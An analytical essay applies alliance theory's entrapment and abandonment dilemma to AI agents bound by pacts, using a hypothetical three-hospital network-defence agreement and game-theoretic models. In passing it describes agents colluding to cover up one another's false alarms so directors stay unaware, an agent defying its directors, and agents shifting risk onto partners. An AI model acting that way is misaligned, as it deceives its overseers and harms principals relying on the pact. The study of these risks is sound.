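# Entrapment and abandonment when AI agents act for coalitions

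## Entrapment and abandonment between allied states

Entrapment and abandonment are the two main risks of belonging to an alliance. Entrapment occurs when an alliance draws a state into a conflict that a partner's risky conduct caused and that the state would otherwise have avoided. Abandonment occurs when a partner fails to give support that the alliance had led the state to expect. Political scientists developed both ideas to explain how states treat their allies, and found that a state that guards against one risk usually makes the other more likely. The question is how far this dilemma also applies to AI agents that serve several parties at once or are bound by agreement to other parties' agents.

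An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and acts towards a goal with limited human involvement. Its principal is the person, organisation or state it acts for and answers to. Two or more principals form a coalition when they agree to support one another for some purpose, directly or through their agents. Their pact is the agreement on what support they owe one another and when. A partner is another member of the coalition, or the agent acting for it, and an adversary is a party outside the coalition that is in conflict with a member.

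### A pact between three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each run an AI agent to defend their computer networks. Under their pact, when someone attacks one hospital, the other two block all traffic from any source it names and lend it computing capacity to keep its systems running under the load. The agents do this without waiting for approval, because an intruder can get through a network before the three hospitals' security directors can approve a response.

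One night A's agent reports an attack from the company that supplies laboratory software to all three hospitals. The software sends blood test orders to the laboratory and returns the results to the wards. B and C have very little evidence beyond A's report.

If hospitals B and C block the supplier, they lose their own test results. That may be worth it if an attacker is coming in through the supplier's systems. But A's agent may have mistaken a poorly announced software update for an intrusion and raised the alarm without checking. Or A may have withheld payment in a fee dispute, leading the supplier to start restricting A's access, which A's agent then classed as hostile. Either way, B and C have been entrapped, because their doctors are working without test results over a mistake or quarrel in which the hospitals had no part.

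Abandonment would occur if the attack were real but B and C left the traffic open and kept their spare capacity for themselves. A would face the attack alone, and might have spent less on its own defences because it was counting on the pact.

B cannot configure its agent to avoid both dangers. If the agent blocks immediately on A's word, B suffers the consequences of every mistake A makes. If the agent requires proof first, it will act too late in some real attacks. A then has a reason to look for better partners once it notices.

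### The ally and the adversary

States have long been in B's position. No higher authority protects them, and Michael Mandelbaum (1981), in the NATO chapter of *The Nuclear Revolution*, argued that they form alliances for this reason. A common culture or politics can strengthen the commitment, he wrote, but its basis is the need for protection. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) credited the same chapter with introducing the concepts of abandonment and entrapment, and built a theory around them. His *Alliance Politics* (1997) applied the theory to twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

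The "security dilemma" in Snyder's first title is an older idea. When one state arms or finds allies purely for its own safety, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motives, so they do the same and all of them become less safe. Snyder applied the idea to alliances in two stages.

In the first stage, states decide whether to ally at all. Snyder assumed that no state is aggressive but none can know the others' intentions, that all are roughly equal in strength, and that once a war has begun it is too late to find allies. Under these assumptions, every state would be tolerably safe, and would avoid the trouble of maintaining an alliance, if none of them allied. But a state that stays out while others ally may be isolated, so they all form alliances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best move whatever the others do, but all are worse off when everyone makes that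 move than if everyone had held back.

Once the alliances exist, each member must make a second choice about how strongly to support its ally in the dispute at hand. Entrapment and abandonment belong to this stage. At the same stage, each member must also choose between firmness and conciliation towards the adversary. The wiser choice depends on what the adversary wants, which the state does not know. If the adversary is content with the status quo, firmness will frighten it into countermeasures, and the two states can drive each other into what Snyder called an insecurity spiral. If the adversary is bent on expansion, conciliation will look like weakness, and the adversary will push harder on this issue and the next.

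A state can seldom decide how to treat its ally separately from how to treat its adversary. In *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2006) write that cooperation in the alliance game generally implies non-cooperation in the adversary game, and vice versa. A promise to support an ally is also a threat to the ally's enemy. Similarly, when A asks B's agent to block the supplier, B cannot help A without shutting the supplier out.

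| The state's choice | Effect on its ally | Effect on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for the ally | Reassures it and keeps it in the alliance, but may embolden it | Deters it, or provokes it |
| Weak or vague support for the ally | Restrains it, but may send it looking for other partners | Leaves room for a settlement, or tempts it to press its demands |
| Firmness towards the adversary | Proves loyalty, but may stiffen the ally in its own quarrels | Stops an expansionist, but alarms an adversary that wanted only safety |
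| Conciliation of the adversary | Discourages recklessness, but raises fears of desertion | Calms an adversary that wanted only safety, but encourages an expansionist |

Strong support emboldens an ally because it reduces what the ally stands to lose. A state that expects to fight alone has good reason to settle. If a more powerful state will share the burden of a war, the ally may hold out and take risks it would never take alone. Economists call this moral hazard and compare it to an insured driver taking less care. The usual example among states is the "blank cheque" that Germany gave Austria-Hungary in 1914. Zagare and Kilgour observe that assured German backing gave Austria less reason to seek a political settlement of its conflict with Serbia.

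A state can guard against entrapment by leaving its ally in some doubt about its support. Snyder compared restraining an ally, by threatening to withhold force, with deterring an enemy, by threatening to use it. An ally that is unsure of help must consult its partner and heed the answer, so a weak, ambiguous commitment gives the partner bargaining power that it would lose by making a firm, explicit one. But deterring the adversary takes a firm commitment, because the adversary may see any doubt as an opportunity to attack.

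Snyder used the term "straddle" for an attempt to combine support for an ally with restraint. The state tries to restrain its ally without alienating it, and to deter the opponent without provoking it. It could in principle tell the ally one thing and the opponent another, but diplomatic messages leak, which limits how far the two can differ. Because the messages have to be ambiguous to serve all four aims, somebody is likely to misread them. Snyder judged that a straddle can turn out better or worse than either plain support or plain restraint.

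Writers disagree about how tightly the two risks are linked. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin (2026) holds that as the risk of entrapment falls, the risk of abandonment necessarily rises. Rubin reserves "entrapment" for a reckless and in effect offensive war that the ally itself wants. Entanglement is the wider case, in which a pact draws a state into a costly conflict whether or not its ally behaved recklessly. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) write more cautiously that support for an ally can raise the risk of entrapment if the ally takes it as encouragement. The cautious version seems better, because support need not embolden every ally, and an emboldened ally is not always a liability. Benson (2013) contests the standard view that an alliance must trade deterring an enemy against emboldening a friend, and shows that under some conditions the ally's added aggressiveness strengthens deterrence.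 So the trade-off is a strong tendency, and a good deal depends on the circumstances of the particular alliance.

### What makes each fear stronger

Snyder named several such circumstances and gave most weight to relative dependence. A state that needs its ally more than the ally needs it worries mainly about abandonment, and will tolerate a good deal of recklessness from the ally rather than risk a break. Its dependence grows as its conflict with the adversary deepens and war seems closer. In the hospital pact, if C has no security staff and relies on A's help, C will tend to block whatever A names, while B, which has a large team, is freer to ask questions.

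A state depends directly on an ally if it needs that ally's forces for its own defence, and indirectly if it must keep the adversary from conquering that ally. Snyder noted that Germany before 1914 could hold its own against Russia, provided that Russia had not conquered Austria first. The stronger member of an alliance usually depends on the weaker one more indirectly than directly, which is why a great power can be unable to drop a small and troublesome ally.

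The balance of dependence also determines which state makes concessions. Before 1914, France tightened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, but tightened its connection with Britain by getting the British to promise more. Snyder attributes the difference to France's bargaining position, which was weaker than Russia's but stronger than Britain's.

The explicitness of the commitment matters too. When an agreement is vague, fear of abandonment is high because each ally knows the other could interpret its way out. A precise agreement reduces that fear, but it also removes the excuses a state could have used to stay out of its ally's foolish war.

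Unusually, shared interests reduce the fear of entrapment and the fear of abandonment at the same time. If two allies oppose an adversary over the same issue, each can expect the other to help, and neither would be fighting only for the other's interests. Problems arise when an ally's dispute is over a place or prize that doesn't matter to the state that must help defend it.

The last factor is past conduct. States have more trust in a partner that stood firm in the previous crisis than in one with a record of picking fights. A state must also consider its own record, since an ally it has let down once may leave rather than risk being let down again. Germany withheld support from Austria in the Balkan crisis of 1913 and gave it without conditions a year later. The theory predicts this sequence, but the sequence does not prove that the first decision caused the second.

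These problems are worse in a multipolar system, where several powers have about equal strength. Allies in such a system need one another badly, and a disappointed ally can find another partner. Each therefore treats its partners' loyalty as fragile and makes concessions to keep it, which limits what it can offer the adversary. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary from 1905, saw that Britain's ever closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. Snyder wrote that Grey could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

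In a bipolar system, where two powers dominate as in the Cold War, abandonment is unlikely. The smaller states have no real alternative to their protector, and it would defend them anyway to keep them out of its rival's hands. The dominant powers can therefore conciliate each other with less concern for their allies, and the allies can quarrel with their protector without much fear of losing it. Snyder thought this was a major reason why the disputes within NATO in the early 1980s lasted so long. He was elaborating a point by the theorist Kenneth Waltz, that the less freely states can change partners, the more flexible their strategies can be.

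That security did not last. Rubin writes that since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, European members of NATO have been asking whether the United States would honour its commitment to defend them. Trump had earlier suggested that the country might not defend allies that missed their spending targets.

### Britain in July 1914

Snyder and his critics have argued most closely over Britain's conduct on the eve of the First World War. Britain had reached loose understandings with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, neither of which obliged it to fight. In April 1912 Grey explained that Britain could not commit itself to joining France against Germany in all circumstances, and would certainly not promise Germany that it would stay out. This middle course worked for a time. When France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1911, Grey held France back and stood firm towards Germany,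 and Germany gave way.

In the summer of 1914, after the heir to the Austrian throne was murdered at Sarajevo, Austria moved against Serbia with Germany's backing. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. Grey again kept Britain's intentions unclear. A plain promise of support might have encouraged France and Russia to take a harder line in a quarrel over the Balkans, where Britain had no real interest. A declaration of neutrality would have left France to face a stronger Germany without British help. On 30 July Grey rejected a German offer to annex no part of France or Belgium in return for British neutrality. On 4 August, as German troops entered Belgium, Britain demanded that Germany respect Belgian neutrality. Germany ignored the demand, and Britain went to war.

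Snyder thought that the war might have been averted if Grey had sided openly with France and Russia early in the crisis and warned Germany unequivocally. Sergei Sazonov, then Russia's foreign minister, made the same complaint in his memoirs. The historian Luigi Albertini also believed that a clear stance could have prevented the war, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed. *Understanding the Design of Security Commitments* reports several scholars' view that British vagueness may have led both camps to act on false beliefs about what Britain would do.

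Zagare and Kilgour defend Grey with a formal model that has three players: a challenger, a protégé and a defender. The challenger may make a demand, and the protégé then gives in or resists. If the protégé resists, the defender chooses whether to support it. If the defender does, the challenger must back down or fight. If the defender doesn't, the protégé has to give in, and may also leave the defender for another ally.

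Zagare and Kilgour attach illustrative values to the outcomes. For the defender, an undisturbed peace is worth 10, a challenger that backs down 8, and an immediate concession by the protégé 4. If the defender stands aside and the protégé nevertheless stays in the alliance, the outcome is worth 2. War is worth 1, and the loss of the protégé 0. Suppose now that the challenger is certain to fight. Supporting the protégé then brings the defender 1. Standing aside brings 2 if the protégé stays and 0 if it leaves, so if *p* is the probability that it leaves, the expected value is 2(1 − *p*). Support is the better choice when

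1 > 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > ½.

Above that threshold, everyone can work out that the defender will fight. The protégé therefore resists, and even a challenger that would rather fight than back down makes no demand, because it values war (1) less than the status quo (4). The defender's fear of losing its ally makes its promise believable, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

Below the threshold, an unconditional promise is not credible because the defender would sometimes do better to break it. The defender's best policy is to support the protégé with some probability less than one, which is a mathematical version of Grey's straddle. With the values above and a challenger sure to fight, that probability is one half. A loyal protégé gets 2 if it concedes at once, 4 if it fights with support, and 0 if it resists and the defender stands aside, so with an even chance of support it expects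 2 whether it resists or concedes. This policy may deter a hesitant challenger, but it never deters a determined one, meaning one that prefers war to backing down.

Zagare and Kilgour conclude that Grey's policy was sound and failed because Germany in 1914 was determined. Their model fits the history loosely in places. France had no obvious option to change sides that July, so they interpret *p* as Britain's uncertainty about what would follow if it stood aside. They also infer Germany's determination largely from its conduct on 4 August, when its army was already marching. That is weak evidence of what Germany would have done a month earlier if it had expected to fight Britain as well, and the German chancellor's surprise at Britain's decision suggests that it had not expected to.

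Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the model assumes everyone knows the defender would rather fight than lose its protégé. In July 1914 hardly anyone could have known that of Britain. The cabinet was divided, many of the governing Liberals opposed entering the war under any conditions, and the public favoured neutrality until German troops marched into Belgium. Snyder replied that these constraints were not absolute, because Grey did eventually tell Germany that Britain could not remain neutral, though too late to affect its decisions. But Grey's colleagues might have disowned an earlier warning, and the Germans could easily have found that out.

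## How far AI agents resemble allied states

The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could not promise France more than the cabinet would honour. An AI agent that promises support is in a similar position, because it acts for someone who may overrule it. How closely agents resemble allied states therefore depends on who made the pact, who carries it out and who can stop it.

### Three arrangements

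A shared agent is one agent that serves several principals. Suppose the three hospitals had hired a single agent to defend all their networks. Hospital A could entrap B and C by giving that agent an exaggerated report, since B and C would have no agents of their own to question the report. The agent could abandon B by using its limited computing capacity for A. B could abandon the others by withdrawing its money or shutting the agent out of its network.

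In a pact between agents, each agent acts for a different principal, and the agents settle the terms themselves. For example, the hospitals' purchasing agents might agree to share scarce drugs before any director had read the terms. If A's agent then starts a dispute with a wholesaler, it can draw in both B's agent and B. B's agent may have made this possible by promising help that B would never have offered. Abandonment can occur when an agent breaks its promise or when its principal disowns that promise.

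In a delegated pact, such as the hospitals' mutual defence pact, the principals make the agreement and their agents carry it out. Directors and agents can both act, so more can go wrong. A's agent can drag all three hospitals into a dispute that A's directors did not want. B's directors can abandon A by halting an agent that was about to help, or B's agent can fail to help A even though B's directors want it to.

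An agent's principals are not always obvious. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does. If the company that built B's agent configured it never to block a medical supplier, A may be counting on help that B cannot give.

No published study appears to apply the alliance dilemma directly to AI agents under a pact. Despite its title, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies how alliances form. Its agents failed to form them when they learned independently by trial and error, and did better once they could make contracts with one another. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight language models play governments in the dispute over Greenland, so the models simulated allies but had no pact of their own to keep. Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is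 Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* discusses the autonomous weapons of military allies. The rest of the comparison is inference from game theory, law and general research on AI agents.

### Five premises

The inference needs five premises:

1. Partners are uncertain of one another's intentions.
2. No authority reliably enforces the pact.
3. Commitments are costly to honour and costly to leave.
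4. Backing a partner changes how much risk it takes.
5. Someone outside the coalition reacts to what its members do.

The uncertainty and the lack of enforcement have the most support in existing work. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) name strategic uncertainty and the inability to make credible commitments as two widely recognised causes of conflict. They use "conflict" for any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This includes wars, but also a failure by two hospitals to lend each other capacity when both would have gained. They doubt that delegating to AI agents will reliably make such situations more cooperative, and warn that it could increase the speed and scale of conflict.

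### Reading a partner's code

An agent's intentions can be hard to see, even for the party it serves. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervisor cannot fully observe a subordinate agent. The agent works from text that the supervisor may never see, nobody can readily interpret its learned parameters, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. A partner hospital usually has less access to the agent than a supervisor does.

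Agents can try to infer each other's intentions from conduct, with mixed results. In *Trilemma (2026)*, Alice's and Carol's agents claimed the same assignment because both women wanted to avoid a colleague called Bob, but the agents had not discussed this reason. In four runs the agents stopped competing and deferred to a third party. In two of these, each agent inferred the other's intent from its moves. In the other two, neither agent ever acted on the possibility that the other woman had the same reason. These runs show that agents can reach a truce without understanding each other, though four runs are too few to show how common such misreadings are.

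But software can read the other side's decision procedure before acting, which governments cannot do. Tennenholtz (2004) worked out the possible consequences in *Program Equilibrium*. Suppose A's agent and B's agent must each decide, once and simultaneously, whether to lend spare computing capacity or keep it. (Tennenholtz's example was two programmers deciding whether to share disk space.) The payoffs below, with A's first, come from a prisoner's dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

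| | B lends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A lends | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by keeping its capacity whatever B does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if B does not keep its own, and 0 instead of −1 if B does. The same is true for B. So both keep their capacity and get 0, when both could have had 2 if neither had kept it.

Suppose each hospital submits a program instead of a choice, and each program reads the other before it acts. Tennenholtz's program lends its capacity if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it. If both hospitals submit this program, each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program keeps its capacity and B gets at most 0. Neither hospital can gain by switching programs on its own, so the pair is a program equilibrium. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome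 that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did all they could to minimize its payoff.

The promise is conditional, which matters because a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*). If A promised unconditionally to lend its capacity, B would do best to accept it and keep its own.

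Requiring an exact copy is fragile because one stray space in B's program would end the cooperation. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a less fragile program in *Robust program equilibrium*. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead used mathematical proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so the two texts don't need to match.

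Two such programs can cooperate even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs will then find that proof and cooperate.

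Outcomes are harder to predict for more complex pairs of programs, even when each program can read all of the other's code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found programs that look certain to defect against each other but in fact cooperate.

Programs can cooperate even when they have only partial information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs incomplete information about each other and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one test, a program cooperated only if its information implied at least an 80% chance of facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This sharp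 threshold depends on an assumption about an open question in proof theory. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allowed full cooperation, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.

These programs differ greatly from a modern AI agent, whose behaviour comes mainly from a large neural network. A reader can find the line in a short program that decides whether to cooperate, but a network's weights are a huge list of numbers with no such line. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that different weights can produce the same behaviour, and that feeding one network's weights into another takes a prohibitive amount of computation and has no clear meaning. Reading ordinary code has limits too, because by Rice's theorem no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave.

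The agent could get round this by writing a short program that governs its conduct under the pact. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed revealing names and comments, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Today's models would probably do better. But a partner would also have to know that the agent will run the program it has shown.

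*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment (2025)* notes that revealing an agent's strategies or source code may be impractical. It can also be unsafe, since a hospital that revealed its security agent's rules would be helping intruders. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* studies commitments that other players or an observer can check from conduct alone. This keeps the program private, but a partner learns of a broken promise only after the fact. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency between agents had not yet found practical applications.

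Even a perfect inspection of the code would show B only how A's agent will respond to a given report or reading, not whether the supplier really attacked A or whether A had stopped paying its bills. Inspection therefore protects B better against abandonment than against entrapment, because entrapment depends on how the conflict started.

### Enforcement and exit

Hospitals can sue one another, which allied states cannot usefully do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the economics of delegation and the common law of agency already offer robust ways to analyse the problems AI agents raise. The premise that nobody enforces the pact is therefore too strong for firms under one legal system. A court cannot rescue A during an attack, but B has a reason to help because it might otherwise have to pay damages later.

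It is harder for a court to decide whose promise it was. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that US law expects of a human agent. Riedl and Desai add that computer science has neglected questions of loyalty. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped. This uncertainty matters most for a pact between agents, because B can deny that its agent had the authority to bind it. In a delegated pact, the directors have signed, so the case is more familiar to a court.

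The operator of a platform on which agents deal with each other could act faster than a court. It might suspend an agent that broke a promise, or hold a deposit and pay it to the injured partner automatically. But it can punish only members that use the platform, and only for behaviour it can observe. The basic tools are also unfinished. *Agents of Chaos* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity, authorisation and security the priorities of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

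Enforcement doesn't remove the dilemma. Like a precisely worded treaty, it makes abandonment less likely and entrapment more likely. But a court can rule on a partner's conduct, and allied states have nobody to do that. Britain, for example, had nobody to rule on Russia's conduct in July 1914. A court could release B from its duty because A had provoked the supplier, and A would be more careful if it expected that.

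AI agents also differ from allied states in how easy exit is. A state that deserts its ally keeps the same name and neighbours, whereas the principal of an AI agent can halt it, replace it or run many copies of it, and a new agent has no record of desertion. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to attract little trust by default, partly because their deployers can create and destroy them so easily.

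Yet the harm from a pact falls mostly on the principals. If hospital B blocks the supplier, B's doctors lose their test results, whichever version of its agent made the decision. If B deserts A, A's directors will blame hospital B and care little what software it runs next year. Replacing an agent lets a principal escape its record only if partners cannot tell whom the agent acts for. Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents for this reason.

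The off switch lets B's directors leave A's quarrel within seconds, which protects B if the quarrel is foolish but leaves A without support if it is justified. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives principals an incentive to give up their own control over the decision. They call the power to commit "dual-use" because it can support threats and extortion as well as trust. Their extreme example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, which would have left little chance to turn back once triggered.

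Keeping a human in charge does not always help. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down an allied British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, and they trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues see other dangers in rigid promises. Partners can exploit an agent that always cooperates. Parties may rush to commit before their rivals and make promises that they cannot all keep. In a large network, commitments triggered by a few agents could spread and do far more damage than anyone intended.

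Unlike states, AI agents can be copies of one another and so make the same mistakes. If all three hospitals run agents built on the same model, B's agent may misread the supplier's update exactly as A's did, which would make B's check of A's report less reliable than it appears.

### Risk-taking and outside reactions

A government may grow bolder when it has a strong ally. An AI agent acting for one coalition member, A, may do the same, though this is less obvious. Weighing costs and benefits for A alone is enough to make the agent bolder, even if it has no emotions.

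Suppose A's agent puts the probability of an attack at *p*. Raising the alarm saves A a loss of *L* if the attack is real, and costs A an amount *c* in missing test results if it is not. The alarm is worthwhile for A when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Let *c* be 2. If A has no partners, blocking the supplier saves it 6, so the agent should act when *p* exceeds 2/8, or one in four. With help from B and C, the alarm saves A 18, and the threshold falls to 2/20, or one in ten. But a false alarm now costs each of the three hospitals 2, so the right threshold for the coalition as a whole is 6/24, still one in four. A's agent will therefore raise alarms that are good for A but bad for the coalition when *p* is between one in ten and one in four.

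The numbers are invented. The effect occurs only if the agent takes the pact into account because of its training, its instructions or the settings A chooses. An agent with a fixed alarm threshold would not change its behaviour, though A's directors might still cut their security budget. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent could use commitment devices to shift risks to others and behave irresponsibly, but they present this as a possibility, not an experimental finding. Of the five premises, this one most needs evidence from agents themselves.

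The premise about outside reactions holds for only some coalitions. Agents that schedule a shared operating theatre can let one another down, but no adversary is watching for signs of weakness, so they do not have to choose between firmness and conciliation. Agents that handle computer security do face this choice. The supplier may respond to being blocked by cutting off all three hospitals, although it was at odds only with A. And if B and C block whatever A names, an intruder who fools A's agent can make all three hospitals cut themselves off from their own laboratory.

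Oktenli sees a similar weakness in military alliances. An adversary may be able to divide allies where their machines have different authority to act, so Oktenli proposes making that authority legible, compatible and reversible across the alliance.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

When an agent lets a partner down, the fault may lie in its relationship with its own principal or with the other agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the two in a formal model. In a delegation game, the same moves give one set of payoffs to the agents and another to their principals, and the agents choose their moves based on their own payoffs. A control failure occurs when an agent departs from its principal's wishes. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each is doing what its principal wants.

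In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that takes it alone and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car that takes it alone and 0 if both take it. The motorway is worth more to each car whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both take it and get 3 each. This is a cooperation failure, because they would have averaged 4 if they had split up. If one of the passengers wanted to see the beach, there is also a control failure.

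Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into alignment and capabilities, which gives four measures:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, from 0 when they are opposite to 1 when they are identical.
- Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences agree with their joint welfare.
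- Collective capability is how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards the best joint outcome.

Even under perfect control, where every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes, a game's only equilibrium can provably waste almost all the welfare at stake. In the capacity-lending game, for example, perfectly loyal agents for A and B will abandon each other if they have no way to make conditional promises.

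Even with perfect control and perfect cooperation, the agents may not reach the best outcome overall. They will reach one that nobody could improve for one principal without harming another, but they may weigh their principals' stakes wrongly. If A's agent gives a late payment as much weight as B's agent gives a late blood test, their compromise will favor A too much.

In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in such small games.

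Entrapment and abandonment can each arise from either kind of failure, as the hospitals show.

| | Control failure | Cooperation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entrapment of B | A's agent mistakes an update for an attack and calls for help that A's directors would not have wanted | A's directors want backing in their fee dispute, and A's agent faithfully obtains it |
| Abandonment of A | B's directors want to help, but B's agent keeps the spare capacity | B's directors prefer to keep the capacity, and B's agent faithfully keeps it |

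Alliance theory is mostly about the cooperation failures. Better engineering can prevent the control failures, but it may make the cooperation failures worse, since an agent that pursues A's interests more skilfully will also be better at shifting the burden onto B. Cooperation between agents is not always good for their principals, either. Duclaux and colleagues are chiefly worried about collusion, in which agents that should be checking one another cooperate to evade the checks. For example, if the hospitals' agents covered up one another's false alarms, the directors would not know how often the pact was misfiring.

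The model by Sourbut and colleagues gives each principal exactly one agent and lets only the agents act. It therefore suits a pact between agents, but not a shared agent or a delegated pact in which directors can step in. They leave both extensions to future work. They measure success by the average payoff of all the players. Including an intruder as a player would require a different measure, because the hospitals would not want the intruder's gains to count.

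## How an agent is drawn into a partner's conflict

Whether hospital A has entrapped hospital B depends on what A did before it called for help. In *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011), the political scientist Tongfi Kim uses the ally's conduct to distinguish entrapment from other entanglement. For Kim, an alliance entangles a state when it compels the state to help in a burdensome and unprofitable venture. Kim counts this as entrapment only if the ally caused the trouble through a risky or offensive policy that the alliance agreement did not provide for.

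If the trouble began when A withheld payment from the laboratory supplier, then A has entrapped B, since A caused the conflict and B's agent joined it only because of the pact.

If A's agent mistook a software update for an intrusion, whether A has entrapped B depends on how careful the agent was. An agent that raised the alarm without looking at the supplier's update notices took a risk that B would bear, so A has entrapped B even though nobody at A meant any harm. If the agent made every check that a competent defender would make and the update still looked like an intrusion, the pact has entangled B, but A has not entrapped it. The two cases will often be hard to tell apart, because few pacts are likely to specify how much checking is enough.

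If an intruder reached A through the supplier's systems, the loss of B's test results is one that B agreed to accept. This is entanglement if B would otherwise have left the supplier connected. But B uses the same supplier and might have wanted to cut the connection for its own safety, so it may not have been entangled at all. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, asks whether the stronger state would have fought without its weaker ally's efforts to drag it in. If it would have, it simply intervened in its own interest.

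### Chain gangs, emboldened allies and spirals

A state may also follow an ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) call this chain-ganging. (Glenn Snyder, who wrote on the alliance dilemma, is a different author.) They take the idea from Kenneth Waltz, who used the example of 1914. If Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. A state in that position cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of the war.

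Christensen and Snyder argue that chain-ganging took hold before 1914 because governments believed attackers had the advantage, so an ally left to itself might quickly fall. Before 1939, governments believed defenders had the advantage, and each left the task of stopping Germany to the others. Christensen and Snyder think governments were mistaken both times.

In a chain gang, a state has to act for its own safety, even if it has promised nothing. If B kept its patient records on A's servers, for example, it would have to keep A running no matter who had started the quarrel. B would need to move the records to avoid this, because rewriting the pact would leave it just as dependent on A.

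Emboldenment is the extra risk an ally takes because it expects support. It can lead to entrapment, but A can also entrap B without it, since a careless agent might have raised the same false alarm even if it had no partners.

Onea distinguishes an emboldened ally, which assumes its protector will help, from one that deliberately tries to entrap its protector. In the second case, which Onea calls "classic entrapment", the ally expects a refusal and works to overcome it. In the hospital pact, an emboldened A would send a careless alarm and assume B would respond. If A meant to entrap B, it would expect questions and leave the fee dispute out of its report.

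A conflict spiral can form without an ally, because each side is reacting to its adversary. A cuts some of the supplier's access as a precaution, the supplier suspends A's account in response, and A's agent takes the suspension as proof that it was right to worry. If the pact then brings B in, B may be entrapped in a spiral that would have existed without B.

### How often alliances have entrapped states

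Clear cases of an alliance drawing a state into a conflict are scarce. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every military conflict involving the United States from 1948, when it first entered a peacetime alliance, to see how far formal commitments to allies had led it to take part. Over 65 years in which the country had more than 60 allies, Beckley found five apparent cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

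Even these five are doubtful. In each, the United States had other important reasons to act, carefully limited its support, was held back by its allies, or deterred both allies and adversaries from escalating. When it fought alongside allies elsewhere, it was usually because their interests coincided, and American leaders often pressed reluctant allies to join. Beckley blames American overreach mostly on "self-entrapment", Richard Betts's term for leaders' tendency to define national interests too broadly, exaggerate threats and underestimate the cost of intervening.

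Beckley also found at least four conflicts in which allies kept the United States from escalating. In another seven, the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking, or both. The study covers only conflicts, so it leaves out crises that an alliance kept from becoming conflicts and probably understates how often allies restrain each other.

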